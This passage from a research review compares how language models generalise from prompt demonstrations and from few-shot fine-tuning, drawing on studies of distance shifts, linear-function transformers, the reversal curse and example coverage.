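| Does this path visit every point of the graph once? | 89% | 100 | 93% | – |
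| Is the vending machine's final balance right? | 81% | 10 | 94% | 84% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 100 | 90% | 95% |
| Do these moves join two parts of a maze path? | 77% | 100 | 83% | – |
| Do these stack operations give this result? | 73% | 50 | 92% | 72% |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63% | 50 | 70% | – |
| Is the second half the first half reversed? | 61% | 100 | 77% | 72% |
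| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16% | 5 | 20% | – |

de Wynter gave 5% of the inputs a wrong label on purpose, which limits a model that has learned the rule to about 95%. The models therefore solved the "abcabb" task. A simple machine that reads its input once with a fixed amount of memory can solve both that task and the maze-solving task, yet their averages differ by 31 points.

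In seven of the nine tasks, accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 demonstrations, far more than most prompts contain. Pretraining gives a model little help with strings of arbitrary symbols. Other prompts may need fewer demonstrations. A translation prompt, for example, mostly has to identify a task the model already knows.

The baselines include decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new input the most common label among the most similar training examples. Nearest neighbours simply copies labels from its examples, and it scored 72% on the reversal task, 11 points above the language models' average. But the baselines were trained on 2,000 examples, while no prompt had more than 100. The best single language model beat the best baseline on every task with a baseline except counting zeros.

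### How much accuracy does distance cost?

de Wynter fitted a line to accuracy as the number of demonstrations rose and another as the distance grew. The slopes below are in percentage points per step, for example from 20 demonstrations to 50 or from a distance of 0.2 to 0.45. (This reading of the units matches the standard deviations given with them.)

| What the prompt contains besides demonstrations | Per step up in demonstrations | Per step up in distance |
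|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.3 | −0.4 |
| A description of the task | +4.4 | −0.5 |
| A description with the formal rules that generate the inputs | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| A description that the model has optimised itself | +5.4 | −0.5 |
| A scheme for working step by step (chain of thought) | +3.3 | −1.4 |
| Random words in place of a description | +11 | −0.2 |

Over the four steps from nearest to furthest, chain-of-thought prompts lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy and most others lost about 2. GPT-4o with chain of thought lost the most, about 11. These declines are small for what de Wynter calls brittleness, but the averages include prompts with very few demonstrations. With those prompts, many models were already close to the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, so they had little accuracy to lose.

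A larger distance can also mean longer inputs, as well as different symbol frequencies. In the zero-counting task the strings stayed at 17 or 18 characters at every distance, but in the reversal task their average length rose from 86 characters to 567. Reversal also had the steepest average decline, 1.7 points per step, so some of the loss probably comes from the longer inputs.

Chain-of-thought prompts gave the best result on four tasks, but their performance also fell the most as test inputs became less like the examples. This loss varied widely between models and tasks, with a standard deviation (1.9) larger than the average loss. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, which de Wynter scored as zero. When the analysis excluded those answers, the sensitivity of chain-of-thought prompts to this difference became hard to detect.

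Theory gives a reason to expect worked steps to transfer badly. According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on complete reasoning traces can fit its training data by relying on text outside its current subtask, a shortcut that fails when the surrounding text changes. Solving each subtask in a separate context rules the shortcut out. The result concerns training, but a model that reads worked steps in a prompt has the same kind of irrelevant text available to it.

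Surprisingly, prompts that opened with random words (the last row of the table) reached 80% on counting zeros with 100 demonstrations, the same as the best ordinary prompt, and 92% on finding "abcabb" with 50. On the graph task they never got above 68%, compared with 89% for the best ordinary prompt. A description appears only once, so its influence should fade as more demonstrations follow it. Tong and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed misleading instruction.

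In another test, run only on GPT-4o, all the demonstrations had the same label. Average accuracy was at least as high as with both labels, so the model can't have been learning mainly by contrasting "yes" cases with "no" cases. Drawing a new random set of demonstrations for every question lowered average accuracy from 48% to 43%.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024. De Wynter left out reasoning models because users cannot control their built-in chain of thought, but conjectures that these models would score higher and still lose accuracy as test inputs become less like the examples.

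### When two rules fit the same sentences

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that reveals which wrong rule a model is following, something a decline in accuracy alone does not show. The researchers gave ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families up to eight demonstrations that turn statements into questions. For example, "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" becomes "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?"

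Two rules for turning a statement into a question fit every demonstration. One moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, as English grammar requires, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They give different results for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the first auxiliary belongs to the clause about the newt. The grammatical rule gives a question that begins "Haven't my zebras", and the positional rule gives one that begins "Have my zebras". A model that always used the positional rule would score 100% on sentences like the demonstrations and 0% on sentences like this one.

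A second task was to change verbs from the past tense to the present. In each demonstration, the nouns were either all singular or all plural, so the verb was the same whether it agreed with the subject or with the nearest noun. The test sentences mixed singular and plural nouns. In "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras", for example, the verb should become "entertains" to agree with "yak", but agreement with the nearest noun, "ravens", would give "entertain".

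All the models except GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on familiar sentence types. Their accuracy on unfamiliar types varied widely, and size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters and extra training on program code, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at forming questions. Mueller and colleagues found that models pretrained on more code generally did better, perhaps because code, like language, has nested structure. In the question task, worked steps that labelled the parts of each sentence tended to raise accuracy on familiar types but not on unfamiliar ones, so testing only familiar types would have overestimated the value of those steps.

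These models had all been trained on enormous amounts of grammatical English, so their prior should have favoured the grammatical rule. That makes the positional errors more informative. One GPT-3.5 model also made a different kind of error. It often moved whichever verb was affirmative, a third rule that the researchers had not built into the test.

### Near neighbours and stated rules

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models answer new cases by first working out the rule. Each prompt gave five examples of a hidden operation on a list of numbers. One operation turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The models had to either state the rule or apply it to a new list. With lists of three numbers, Claude 3.5 got 79% of new cases right but stated the rule correctly only 44% of the time. GPT-4o scored 68% and 41%.

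Li and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at reasoning from rules but good at reasoning from examples close to the test input. A model that has been shown [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7] can use that example to work out the output for [3, 4, 7], where only the second number differs, by one. They report that such examples improve accuracy considerably, but only for test inputs close to them.

The gap between stating and applying a rule is weaker evidence, since people also speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. Similarly, the attention heads in Gemma-2 that pass on "add one" implement a rule that isn't expressed in words. Li and colleagues tested whether new cases were simply easier to guess by corrupting one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters on both tasks, which suggests that lucky guessing did not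 produce the gap.

Demonstrations can also be too simple for the test input. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) asked models for hypotheses that explain observations about a hierarchy of concepts. When the test hierarchy had three or four levels, eight worked demonstrations with equally deep hierarchies improved the answers. Eight demonstrations with a single level and a single hypothesis brought no significant improvement, although they covered every type of task in the test.

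Newer models can also lose accuracy when they have to work from a stated rule. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a model first writes a strategy from the demonstrations without seeing the test input, then uses it to answer. On one set of BIG-Bench tasks, accuracy fell from 73.7% with ordinary demonstrations to 61.7% for GPT-5, from 84.0% to 78.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 53.3% to 38.3% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But GPT-5 improved from 85.5% to 97.9% on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning.

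Wang and colleagues then trained the Qwen3 model to write better strategies by rewarding those that led to correct answers, and its accuracy on the BIG-Bench tasks rose to 63.0%. Its strategies also depended less on any single demonstration. When the researchers removed one of three demonstrations, the meaning of the strategy shifted by 0.087 on their scale, compared with 0.325 before training. They call the BIG-Bench tasks out-of-distribution because they differ from the tasks used in this training. They did not vary how much the test inputs differed from the demonstrations, so their results do not settle de Wynter's conjecture about reasoning models.

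### Training a transformer on nothing but functions

In de Wynter's experiments the rule stays fixed while the inputs change. To find out what happens when the rule itself is new to the model, researchers need to know every rule it met in training. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* introduced the set-up that most such studies now use:

1. Draw a random list of 20 numbers, w. This defines a linear function, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, which multiplies each of the 20 numbers in an input x by the corresponding number in w and adds up the results.
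2. Draw random inputs and compute their outputs, to make a prompt of the form $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$
3. Train a transformer to predict each output from everything before it, then start again with a new function.

If $P^i$ is the prompt up to and including input number i + 1, the training minimises the average squared error over all positions:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k} \left(M_\theta(P^i) - f(x_{i+1})\right)^2\right].$$

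Here θ stands for the weights, $M_\theta$ for the model and k for the number of demonstrations before the last input. The transformer has 9.5 million parameters and never processes text.

After training, the transformer can learn a new linear function from the prompt almost as well as least squares, the standard statistical method, which recovers the function exactly from 20 demonstrations. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40. Memorisation cannot explain this, because even the closest match among the 32 million functions used in training would have given an error of about 0.2.

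The transformer also did not simply copy answers from the nearest demonstrations. In one test, the numbers in each position of the input had the same sign across all the demonstrations, while the test input had random signs and so almost always came from a different region. With 40 demonstrations, the error rose only to 0.004, far below that of a nearest-neighbour method. When the test input lay in a direction about which the demonstrations gave no information, the model answered close to zero, which is the best available guess.

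Changing the size of the numbers was more damaging. With 40 demonstrations, the errors were:

| Multiplied by | Error when the inputs change | Error when the functions change |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.0012 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.028 |

Least squares would make no error in any row, because tripling every input does not make the problem harder. The transformer had learned a procedure that works like least squares on inputs of roughly the usual size.

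*A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) shifted the inputs instead of stretching them. The ten numbers in each input varied around 0 in training and around 2 or 4 in the tests. Transformers got gradually worse under the smaller shift and showed no in-context learning under the larger one. The shifts also make the input vectors about 2.2 and 4.1 times as long as usual, so this result agrees well with the table. A model's performance on ordinary inputs did not predict its performance on shifted ones.

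Strictly speaking, even the larger shift stays within the support, because the bell-shaped training distribution gives every possible input some probability density. But inputs centred on 4 in all ten positions are so improbable that one would never appear in training. As with the legal threats in the company's mailbox, the problem is coverage. Goddard and colleagues suggest that more varied training inputs might have prevented the failure. When they tested this, they found some improvement, though the results were noisy.

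### Choosing among familiar families of functions

When only the inputs shift, the function the model has to infer is still linear. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the type of function. They trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each transformer on all three types.

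Each transformer behaved as if every function belonged to the family it had trained on. Given enough demonstrations from another family, its error approached that of an ordinary model from the training family fitted to the same demonstrations. For example, if a model that can fit only straight lines through zero is given the pairs −1 → 1, 0 → 0 and 1 → 1, its best fit is a flat line. It therefore predicts 0 for an input of 2, although the true rule is squaring and the answer is 4. The line would stay flat even with more demonstrations, if they were spread evenly on both sides of zero.

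The model uses the demonstrations fully to find the best answer among the functions it knows, rather than copying a demonstration or reverting to the prior. It succeeds if one of its families of functions happens to contain the new one. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* found that a transformer trained on functions computed by small neural networks could also learn linear functions, which such networks can reproduce exactly.

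A transformer trained on all three families did about as well on four new types of function as whichever single-family transformer was best at each. Wang and colleagues derive how this choice works for a simplified mixture of linear tasks. For two training tasks α and β, the weights that the ideal model gives them after the prompt, $\tilde{\pi}_\alpha$ and $\tilde{\pi}_\beta$, satisfy

$$\frac{\tilde{\pi}_\alpha}{\tilde{\pi}_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\, \exp(\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w),$$

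where $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ are the tasks' shares of the training data. $\Psi_\mu$ favours the task whose training inputs were more like those in the prompt, and $\Psi_w$ favours the task whose function fits the demonstrations better. They correspond to the two factors in the likelihood of a demonstration, one for the input and one for the output given the input.

When several training tasks fitted the demonstrations about equally badly, the model gave most of the weight to the task whose inputs were most similar to those in the demonstrations. Familiar-looking inputs can therefore lead a model to use a function that doesn't fit, just as a learner shown five billing complaints can conclude that a style of reply is only for billing.

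Transformers trained on up to a million linear functions were no better at quadratic functions or small neural networks than those trained on a thousand.

### A wide enough range of training tasks

Goddard and colleagues varied how different the training tasks were from one another. In their experiment, each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space. When the training range was narrow, error was low only within that range. But once the range extended to about 120 degrees from its centre, error was low in every direction, including those almost opposite the centre. With noisy outputs, this happened at about 135 degrees.

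An ideal Bayesian learner could not generalise to directions outside its training range, because it gives them a prior probability of zero. The best it can do is choose the closest direction inside the range. Transformers trained on a range of 45 degrees or more did better than that on tasks almost opposite the centre, and they could do so because they were not ideal Bayesian learners. This limits how far the zero-prior argument applies to real models.

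When there were too few demonstrations to determine the function, specialised models with a range of up to about 90 degrees beat least squares on tasks within their range, because they had a built-in assumption that the function lay there.

In ten dimensions, a range of 120 degrees contains about 94% of all directions, so the training left out only the most extreme 6%. The transition came at about the same angle in three dimensions, even though the same range leaves out a quarter of all directions there. Transformers with two, three and ten layers also all changed at about 120 degrees, so depth made no difference.

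The number of tasks also mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed on new ones, even within the training range. Models trained on enough tasks from a narrow range learned new tasks within that range but not outside it. Only models trained on enough tasks from a wide enough range generalised everywhere.

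Training on a wide range of tasks therefore let models generalise beyond that range, whereas training on a million functions in Wang and colleagues' experiment did not let models generalise beyond the training tasks. The two results are compatible, because every task that Goddard and colleagues tested outside the range was still linear. They found a similar transition when they replaced the linear functions with small neural networks, but the type of function was again the same in training and testing. They also cite work in which transformers failed on linear functions at right angles to those in training, so even within one family, success depends on how the new tasks relate to the old ones.

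### From small transformers to large language models

These experiments show that a transformer trained on examples of tasks can learn either a general procedure or one that works only near its training data. The researchers know every training task, so they can be sure that a test task is new, which is almost never possible with a model trained on the web.

These specific limits are harder to apply to language models. A transformer trained only on linear functions fails on quadratic ones, but a language model's training data includes both, in textbooks and code. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that large models can fit various linear and nonlinear functions from a prompt, and reply that similar tasks may have been in the pretraining data. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, as with GPT-3's success at the made-up labelling task. The 120-degree threshold also has no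 obvious equivalent for language, since nobody knows the angle between tasks such as answering a billing complaint and answering a legal threat. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* leaves open how far large language models learn in this way.

Wang and colleagues also tested pretrained language models. In one test, they labelled example sentences by sentiment, subject or place, but used meaningless strings such as "RqF" as the labels, so the model had to work out which criterion applied. With more demonstrations, it increasingly followed the right one, as predicted by the account that models choose among familiar tasks.

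In another test, the answers to familiar tasks were spelled backwards. In a prompt about capitals, the correct answer for "France" would be "siraP". Llama-3 8B was more likely to answer "ecnarF", the question word spelled backwards. Reversing the given word is probably a more familiar operation than finding the capital and then reversing it.

One test used a rule that was almost certainly absent from pretraining. Each input was a word, which Llama-3 8B represents internally as 4,096 numbers. A random formula applied to the first 30 of these numbers determined which of ten labels was correct. Even with hundreds of demonstrations, the model did little better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, though it did well when it only had to look up the word's label earlier in the prompt.

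The researchers trained a small transformer on a version of the task to show that it was learnable, and the transformer succeeded. But that version represented each word by only 20 numbers and used all of them, so the transformer did not have to discover which 30 of 4,096 numbers mattered. The rule was also unrelated to the words' meaning or spelling, and a person reading the prompt could not have found it either. A failure on a new rule about something visible in the text would be stronger evidence that large models cannot learn new tasks from a prompt.

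## Does fine-tuning on a few examples generalise more narrowly than prompting?

Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning acts only through the weights. The developer measures how low a probability the model gives to each desired output and adjusts the weights to raise it. For an input x with an output made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the usual measure of error, or loss, as

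$$L(\theta) = \log \frac{1}{P_\theta(y_1 \mid x)} + \log \frac{1}{P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)} + \dots + \log \frac{1}{P_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})},$$

where θ stands for the weights and each term depends on the probability of one output token, given the input and the output tokens before it. Each training step then moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

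$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

The gradient ∇L gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

This formula doesn't distinguish between learning a rule and learning incidental features of the examples. If the model gives "cats" a probability of 99% after "cat →", the example adds about 0.01 to the loss, whether the weights now encode the English plural, a tendency to add "s" to short words, or just the pair "cat" and "cats".

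### Repetition and memorisation

A handful of examples provides only a few training steps per pass, so developers usually train on them many times. Even one text can have side effects after a few repetitions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 unusual texts, each in a separate experiment. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

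A keyword spread in this way mainly if the model had given it a probability below about one in 1,000 before training. This pattern was already clear after three presentations of a text. Keywords spread much less to questions on other subjects, such as countries or jobs. When the researchers put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them, a surprising keyword was much less likely to spread. Fine-tuning can therefore generalise too broadly as well as too narrowly, and some narrow training sets change a model's behaviour far more than these texts did.

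The learning rate and the number of passes can partly substitute for each other. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on thousands of mathematical problems with worked solutions. At a learning rate of 0.000002, the model still answered fewer than 70% of its own training problems correctly after ten passes. Higher rates led to memorisation sooner, but a rate of 0.00002 eventually had the same effect. After 20 passes at that rate, the model's perplexity on the solutions to test problems had reached 16, meaning it gave each token a probability of about one in 16 on average. The result at a rate of 0.0002 was similar.

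Accuracy on those test problems stayed above 70%, because a problem can have several valid solutions and the model still found one of them. The costs appeared elsewhere. Ruan and colleagues compared a model after three passes with the same model after ten:

| Test | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, similar to the training problems | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K with a harmless opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
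| Six less similar sets of problems | 60.2% | 58.1% |

These differences are small and come from a single pair of models, so they are modest evidence that memorisation makes a model less flexible.

Kopiczko and colleagues found a large effect in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, a base model, on long worked solutions and kept the total number of training steps fixed. Models trained on 400 solutions 128 times scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on two mathematics competitions and a set of science questions than models trained on 51,200 solutions once. Accuracy kept rising until the model had memorised the training solutions almost perfectly, even though its loss on other solutions from the same source was increasing.

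Part of the gain from repetition came from the model learning to finish its answers. After one pass over the largest set, it completed 24% of its answers within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes over a smaller set. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones, much as random labels do in a prompt. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already has instead of teaching it new ones. Too much repetition can also hurt performance. Qwen3-4B averaged 29.1% with eight passes but 12.4% with 128, although the runs with more passes also used fewer different solutions.

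### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Mathematics problems are a poor test of what a model can infer from new information, because it has met so many similar problems in pretraining. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, avoided this problem by inventing facts. They gave the same facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash in two ways, by fine-tuning and by placing the training set in the prompt, then tested conclusions that follow from the facts but do not appear among them. (For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts confused the model.)

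The clearest result came from one-sentence statements about fictional celebrities that put the name before the description, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the test, the model was given the description and had to rank the right name above three others. It was almost always right with the training set in the prompt, but almost never right after fine-tuning. This failure to retrieve a fact in the opposite order is known as the reversal curse.

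The other tests gave less extreme results. One set had 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the opposite. Prompting beat fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin than in the celebrity test. The made-up words may partly explain this, since the prompted model also did much worse on the celebrity test when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense.

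Another set tested syllogisms, in which two statements imply a third. For example, "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model did better than chance, perhaps because word associations alone sometimes lead to the right conclusion, but the prompted model did much better.

The richest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The relationships were real, such as eagles being birds and birds having wings, but the words were again made up. The model had to recognise rephrased facts, reverse them, combine them into syllogisms, and draw conclusions about a category knowing only which larger category it belonged to. Prompting did better than fine-tuning overall, even on rephrased facts. But the last test was hard for both methods, and prompting hardly helped.

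Here the fine-tuned model also did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that connections between facts give the model another way to reach the answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may not be able to reverse that sentence directly, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it can use that fact to associate eagles with birds. It can't do this with an isolated fact, such as a celebrity's only description.

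Prompting also had no advantage on some tests with a smaller model. The eight-billion-parameter version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on syllogisms when the facts were in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

### Why the fine-tuned model chose the wrong names

Guessing among four names would be right 25% of the time, so a score near zero means that fine-tuning had biased the model towards wrong answers. The training set contained two groups of celebrities. For one group, the name always came before the description. For the other, some examples put the name first and others put the description first. The test questions were all about the first group, but the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had followed descriptions in training, whatever description it was given.

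The loss may explain this. When a name follows a description in a training example, the training step raises that name's score and lowers the scores of the alternatives. Names in the first group never followed a description, so many steps lowered their scores in that position and none raised them.

In principle, the model had the information it needed. Bayes' rule gives the reverse direction from the forward one:

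$$p(\text{name} \mid \text{description}) = \frac{p(\text{description} \mid \text{name})\; p(\text{name})}{p(\text{description})}.$$

But training on the forward direction raises only $p(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$ and doesn't make the network carry out the rest of the calculation. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can presumably find the description and retrieve the name next to it, so the order matters much less.

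Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation by training models to fill in hidden parts of each sentence, which let them learn to predict a name from the description that followed it. On celebrity reversals, the older model BERT-Large scored 86.4% and Gemma-3 4B scored 45.0%, while ordinary next-token training gave scores close to zero. When the researchers hid other parts of the sentences but never the names, both models scored 0%.

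Even the successful models did not seem to store a fact in a form that works in both directions. Their internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found no consistent linear relationship between the two. The models had apparently learned the reverse as a separate fact. (A more complicated relationship could still exist.)

To answer reversed questions, the model needs practice at predicting a name from its description, not just at producing the name. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on 120 celebrities and included examples in which it only had to output one of the names, with no description. It still failed on reversals, even with 16 attempts at each question.

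### Adding inferences to the training set

If a model can draw a conclusion when the facts are in its prompt, a developer can collect such conclusions and train on them. Lampinen and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They gave a language model each training sentence separately and asked for rephrasings and inferences. The prompt included examples, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips".
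2. They put the whole training set in the prompt, followed by one of its documents, and asked for everything that followed from that document in combination with the others.
3. They split most of the documents into single sentences and made each one a separate training example.
4. They added the new text to the original training set and fine-tuned on both.

After this, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the prompted one on celebrity reversals and better on many of the other tests. The inferences are also drawn only once, during training, so later prompts don't need to contain the facts.

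The third step matters because a model learns little from a sentence it can already predict. If a document states a fact and then rephrases it, the model can predict the second version from the first, so there is little loss left to reduce. *New News* (2025) reports that training on questions and answers about a news item taught models the news, but placing the item in front of each question almost completely stopped them from learning it.

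The remedy works because the new training set contains many of the reversals that the model is later tested on. The examples in the first step show the language model how to produce these reversals. To check whether the benefit extends to other facts, Chaudhry and colleagues trained a model on two sets of facts and added inferences for only one set. On the other set, the model did no better than one trained without any added inferences.

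They had more success training a model to reason before it answers. The model was rewarded for correct answers and learned to recall relevant facts from its weights, write them down and combine them. On syllogisms, it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt, and the skill carried over to the set of facts it had not been trained to reason about. Direct reversals remained difficult. Given a description, the model would go through the celebrities one at a time, recall what each was known for and stop when it found a match. This replaces the reversal with a series of forward questions, but it works only if the model generates the right name and recalls the description correctly. Its accuracy on a single attempt was low, well below that of prompting.

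### Tasks instead of facts

Fine-tuning does much better when the examples demonstrate a task the model can already partly perform. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues noted in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) that earlier studies had given prompting an advantage by comparing large prompted models, such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, to fine-tuned models of about 350 million parameters. They tested both methods on the same seven OPT models, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters. In the main experiment, both methods also used the same 16 examples, and fine-tuning went through them 40 times.

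The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test used pairs of sentences that share most of their words, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". A model that relied on shared words would wrongly answer that the second follows from the first.

With examples from the RTE dataset, the fine-tuned models beat the prompted ones on this test by about 12 percentage points at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points at 13 billion, but prompting led by two points at 30 billion. With examples from another dataset, MNLI, fine-tuning led by nine points at 6.7 billion and eight at 13 billion, and the methods were level at 30 billion. Most of the smaller prompted models did no better than always giving the more common answer, so fine-tuning's lead partly reflects how little they learned from their prompts.

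These figures come from versions of the fine-tuned models that the researchers selected for accuracy on familiar inputs. When they selected the versions that did best on the unfamiliar test, smaller models could also generalise well. Selecting versions this way requires some unfamiliar examples, but 50 were enough to identify the better versions of a 13-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning and prompting both mostly failed on a second task, recognising paraphrases.

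OPT models are old and learn poorly from prompts, which may explain why a small test by Lampinen and colleagues gave the opposite result. They invented a procedure for rewriting formulas, in which "sin" becomes "meep" and $b^x$ becomes $x^b$, and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a few worked examples. Prompting was generally better with few examples, such as four or eight, while fine-tuning improved steadily as the number grew. Both methods did about as well on new combinations of familiar rules as on combinations from the examples. However, the score measured overlap with the correct formula, so a partly wrong answer could still score well.

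Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used artificial languages so that models would not have already learned the task in pretraining. Each language was a set of rules for building strings of symbols. They gave 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters between one and 1,024 valid strings, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. They then tested whether each model gave higher probabilities to new valid strings than to strings with one error. The score is the chance that a valid string gets a higher probability than an invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

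Every model scored above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512. Prompting was usually worse, and its scores varied greatly between models. With 32 strings in the prompt, the average score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. Prompting also did worst when the strings used tokens that were rare in pretraining, which is consistent with Gemini's difficulty with nonsense names.

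Ghosh and colleagues then changed up to five of a language's rules without giving the models any strings from the new version. For example, the sequence 1 2 3 became 1 3 2. Fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods did well only on the language with a single change. This test differs from a reversal because the celebrity sentences imply the right answer to a reversed question, whereas nothing in the old language's strings indicates that a rule has changed. A model that had learned the original rules perfectly could reasonably treat 1 3 2 as an error.

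### Why the studies disagree

With larger training sets, how well fine-tuning generalises also depends on the type of task. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples and tested it on data from other sources. Compared with the original model, it was about as good or better at classifying these texts, but worse at writing summaries and questions. They suggest that classification transfers more easily because the possible answers stay the same, whereas a summary of a scientific review looks different from a summary of a news story.

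| Study | What the model learned | Examples | Test | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Facts about fictional celebrities | 3,600 | The same facts reversed | Prompting, by far |
| Lampinen and colleagues | An invented way to rewrite formulas | A few | New combinations of rules | Prompting |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | Pairs with misleading shared words | Fine-tuning at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, about equal at 30 billion |
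| Ghosh and colleagues | The rules of an artificial language | Up to 1,024 | New strings, same rules | Usually fine-tuning |
| Ghosh and colleagues | The rules of an artificial language | Up to 1,024 | Strings with changed rules | About equal |
| Yang and colleagues | Classification | 2,000–6,000 | Texts from other sources | Mostly equal or fine-tuning |
| Yang and colleagues | Writing summaries and questions | 2,000–6,000 | Texts from other sources | Prompting |

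Much of the disagreement arises because some results concern new facts and others concern tasks. A new fact exists only in the training examples, so if they state it in one direction, the fine-tuned model may be able to recall it only in that direction. Pretraining has already partly developed the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so 16 examples need only bring it out. The strength of the model also matters, because prompting depends on how well a model learns from its context, and the OPT models did this much less well than Gemini. More examples also tend to favour fine-tuning when the test inputs follow the same rules as the training data.

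*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on one task can weaken its ability to learn other tasks from demonstrations in the prompt. Yang and colleagues reduced this loss on writing tasks by including demonstrations in the training prompts. However, Malu and colleagues found that this can encourage copying if the demonstrations are too similar to the input.

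With only a handful of examples, fine-tuning and prompting may differ less than results from larger sets suggest. Ghosh and colleagues compared the probabilities the same model gave to the same strings after prompting and after fine-tuning. The two sets of probabilities tended to rise and fall together, and agreed most when the model had learned from only a few strings.

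## How many examples does a model need, and how varied?

With only a handful of examples, the choice of examples may matter more than the choice between prompting and fine-tuning. Three properties of a set are easy to confuse: how many examples it has, how many distinct kinds they belong to, and whether it contains the parts that a test input needs. Suppose a company wants a model to answer an email that complains about a bill and also threatens to sue. The reply needs a part about billing and a part about legal threats. Compare three sets of ten examples:

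| Ten example emails | Distinct kinds | Shows how to answer about billing | Shows how to answer a legal threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billing complaints | 1 | Yes | No |
| One email of each of ten kinds, with no legal threats | 10 | Yes | No |
| Eight billing complaints and two legal threats | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Only the set with two kinds contains both parts, although the set above it is far more varied. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) similarly places a test input outside the coverage of the training data if the data lacks at least one operation the input needs.

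Adding random examples tends to increase all three quantities at once, which is why people confuse them. But a random handful usually lacks the rare kinds of input, like the legal threats in the company's mailbox. It takes 299 random examples to have a 95% chance of including a kind that makes up 1% of inputs, whereas someone choosing deliberately needs only one.

### Many examples of few instructions

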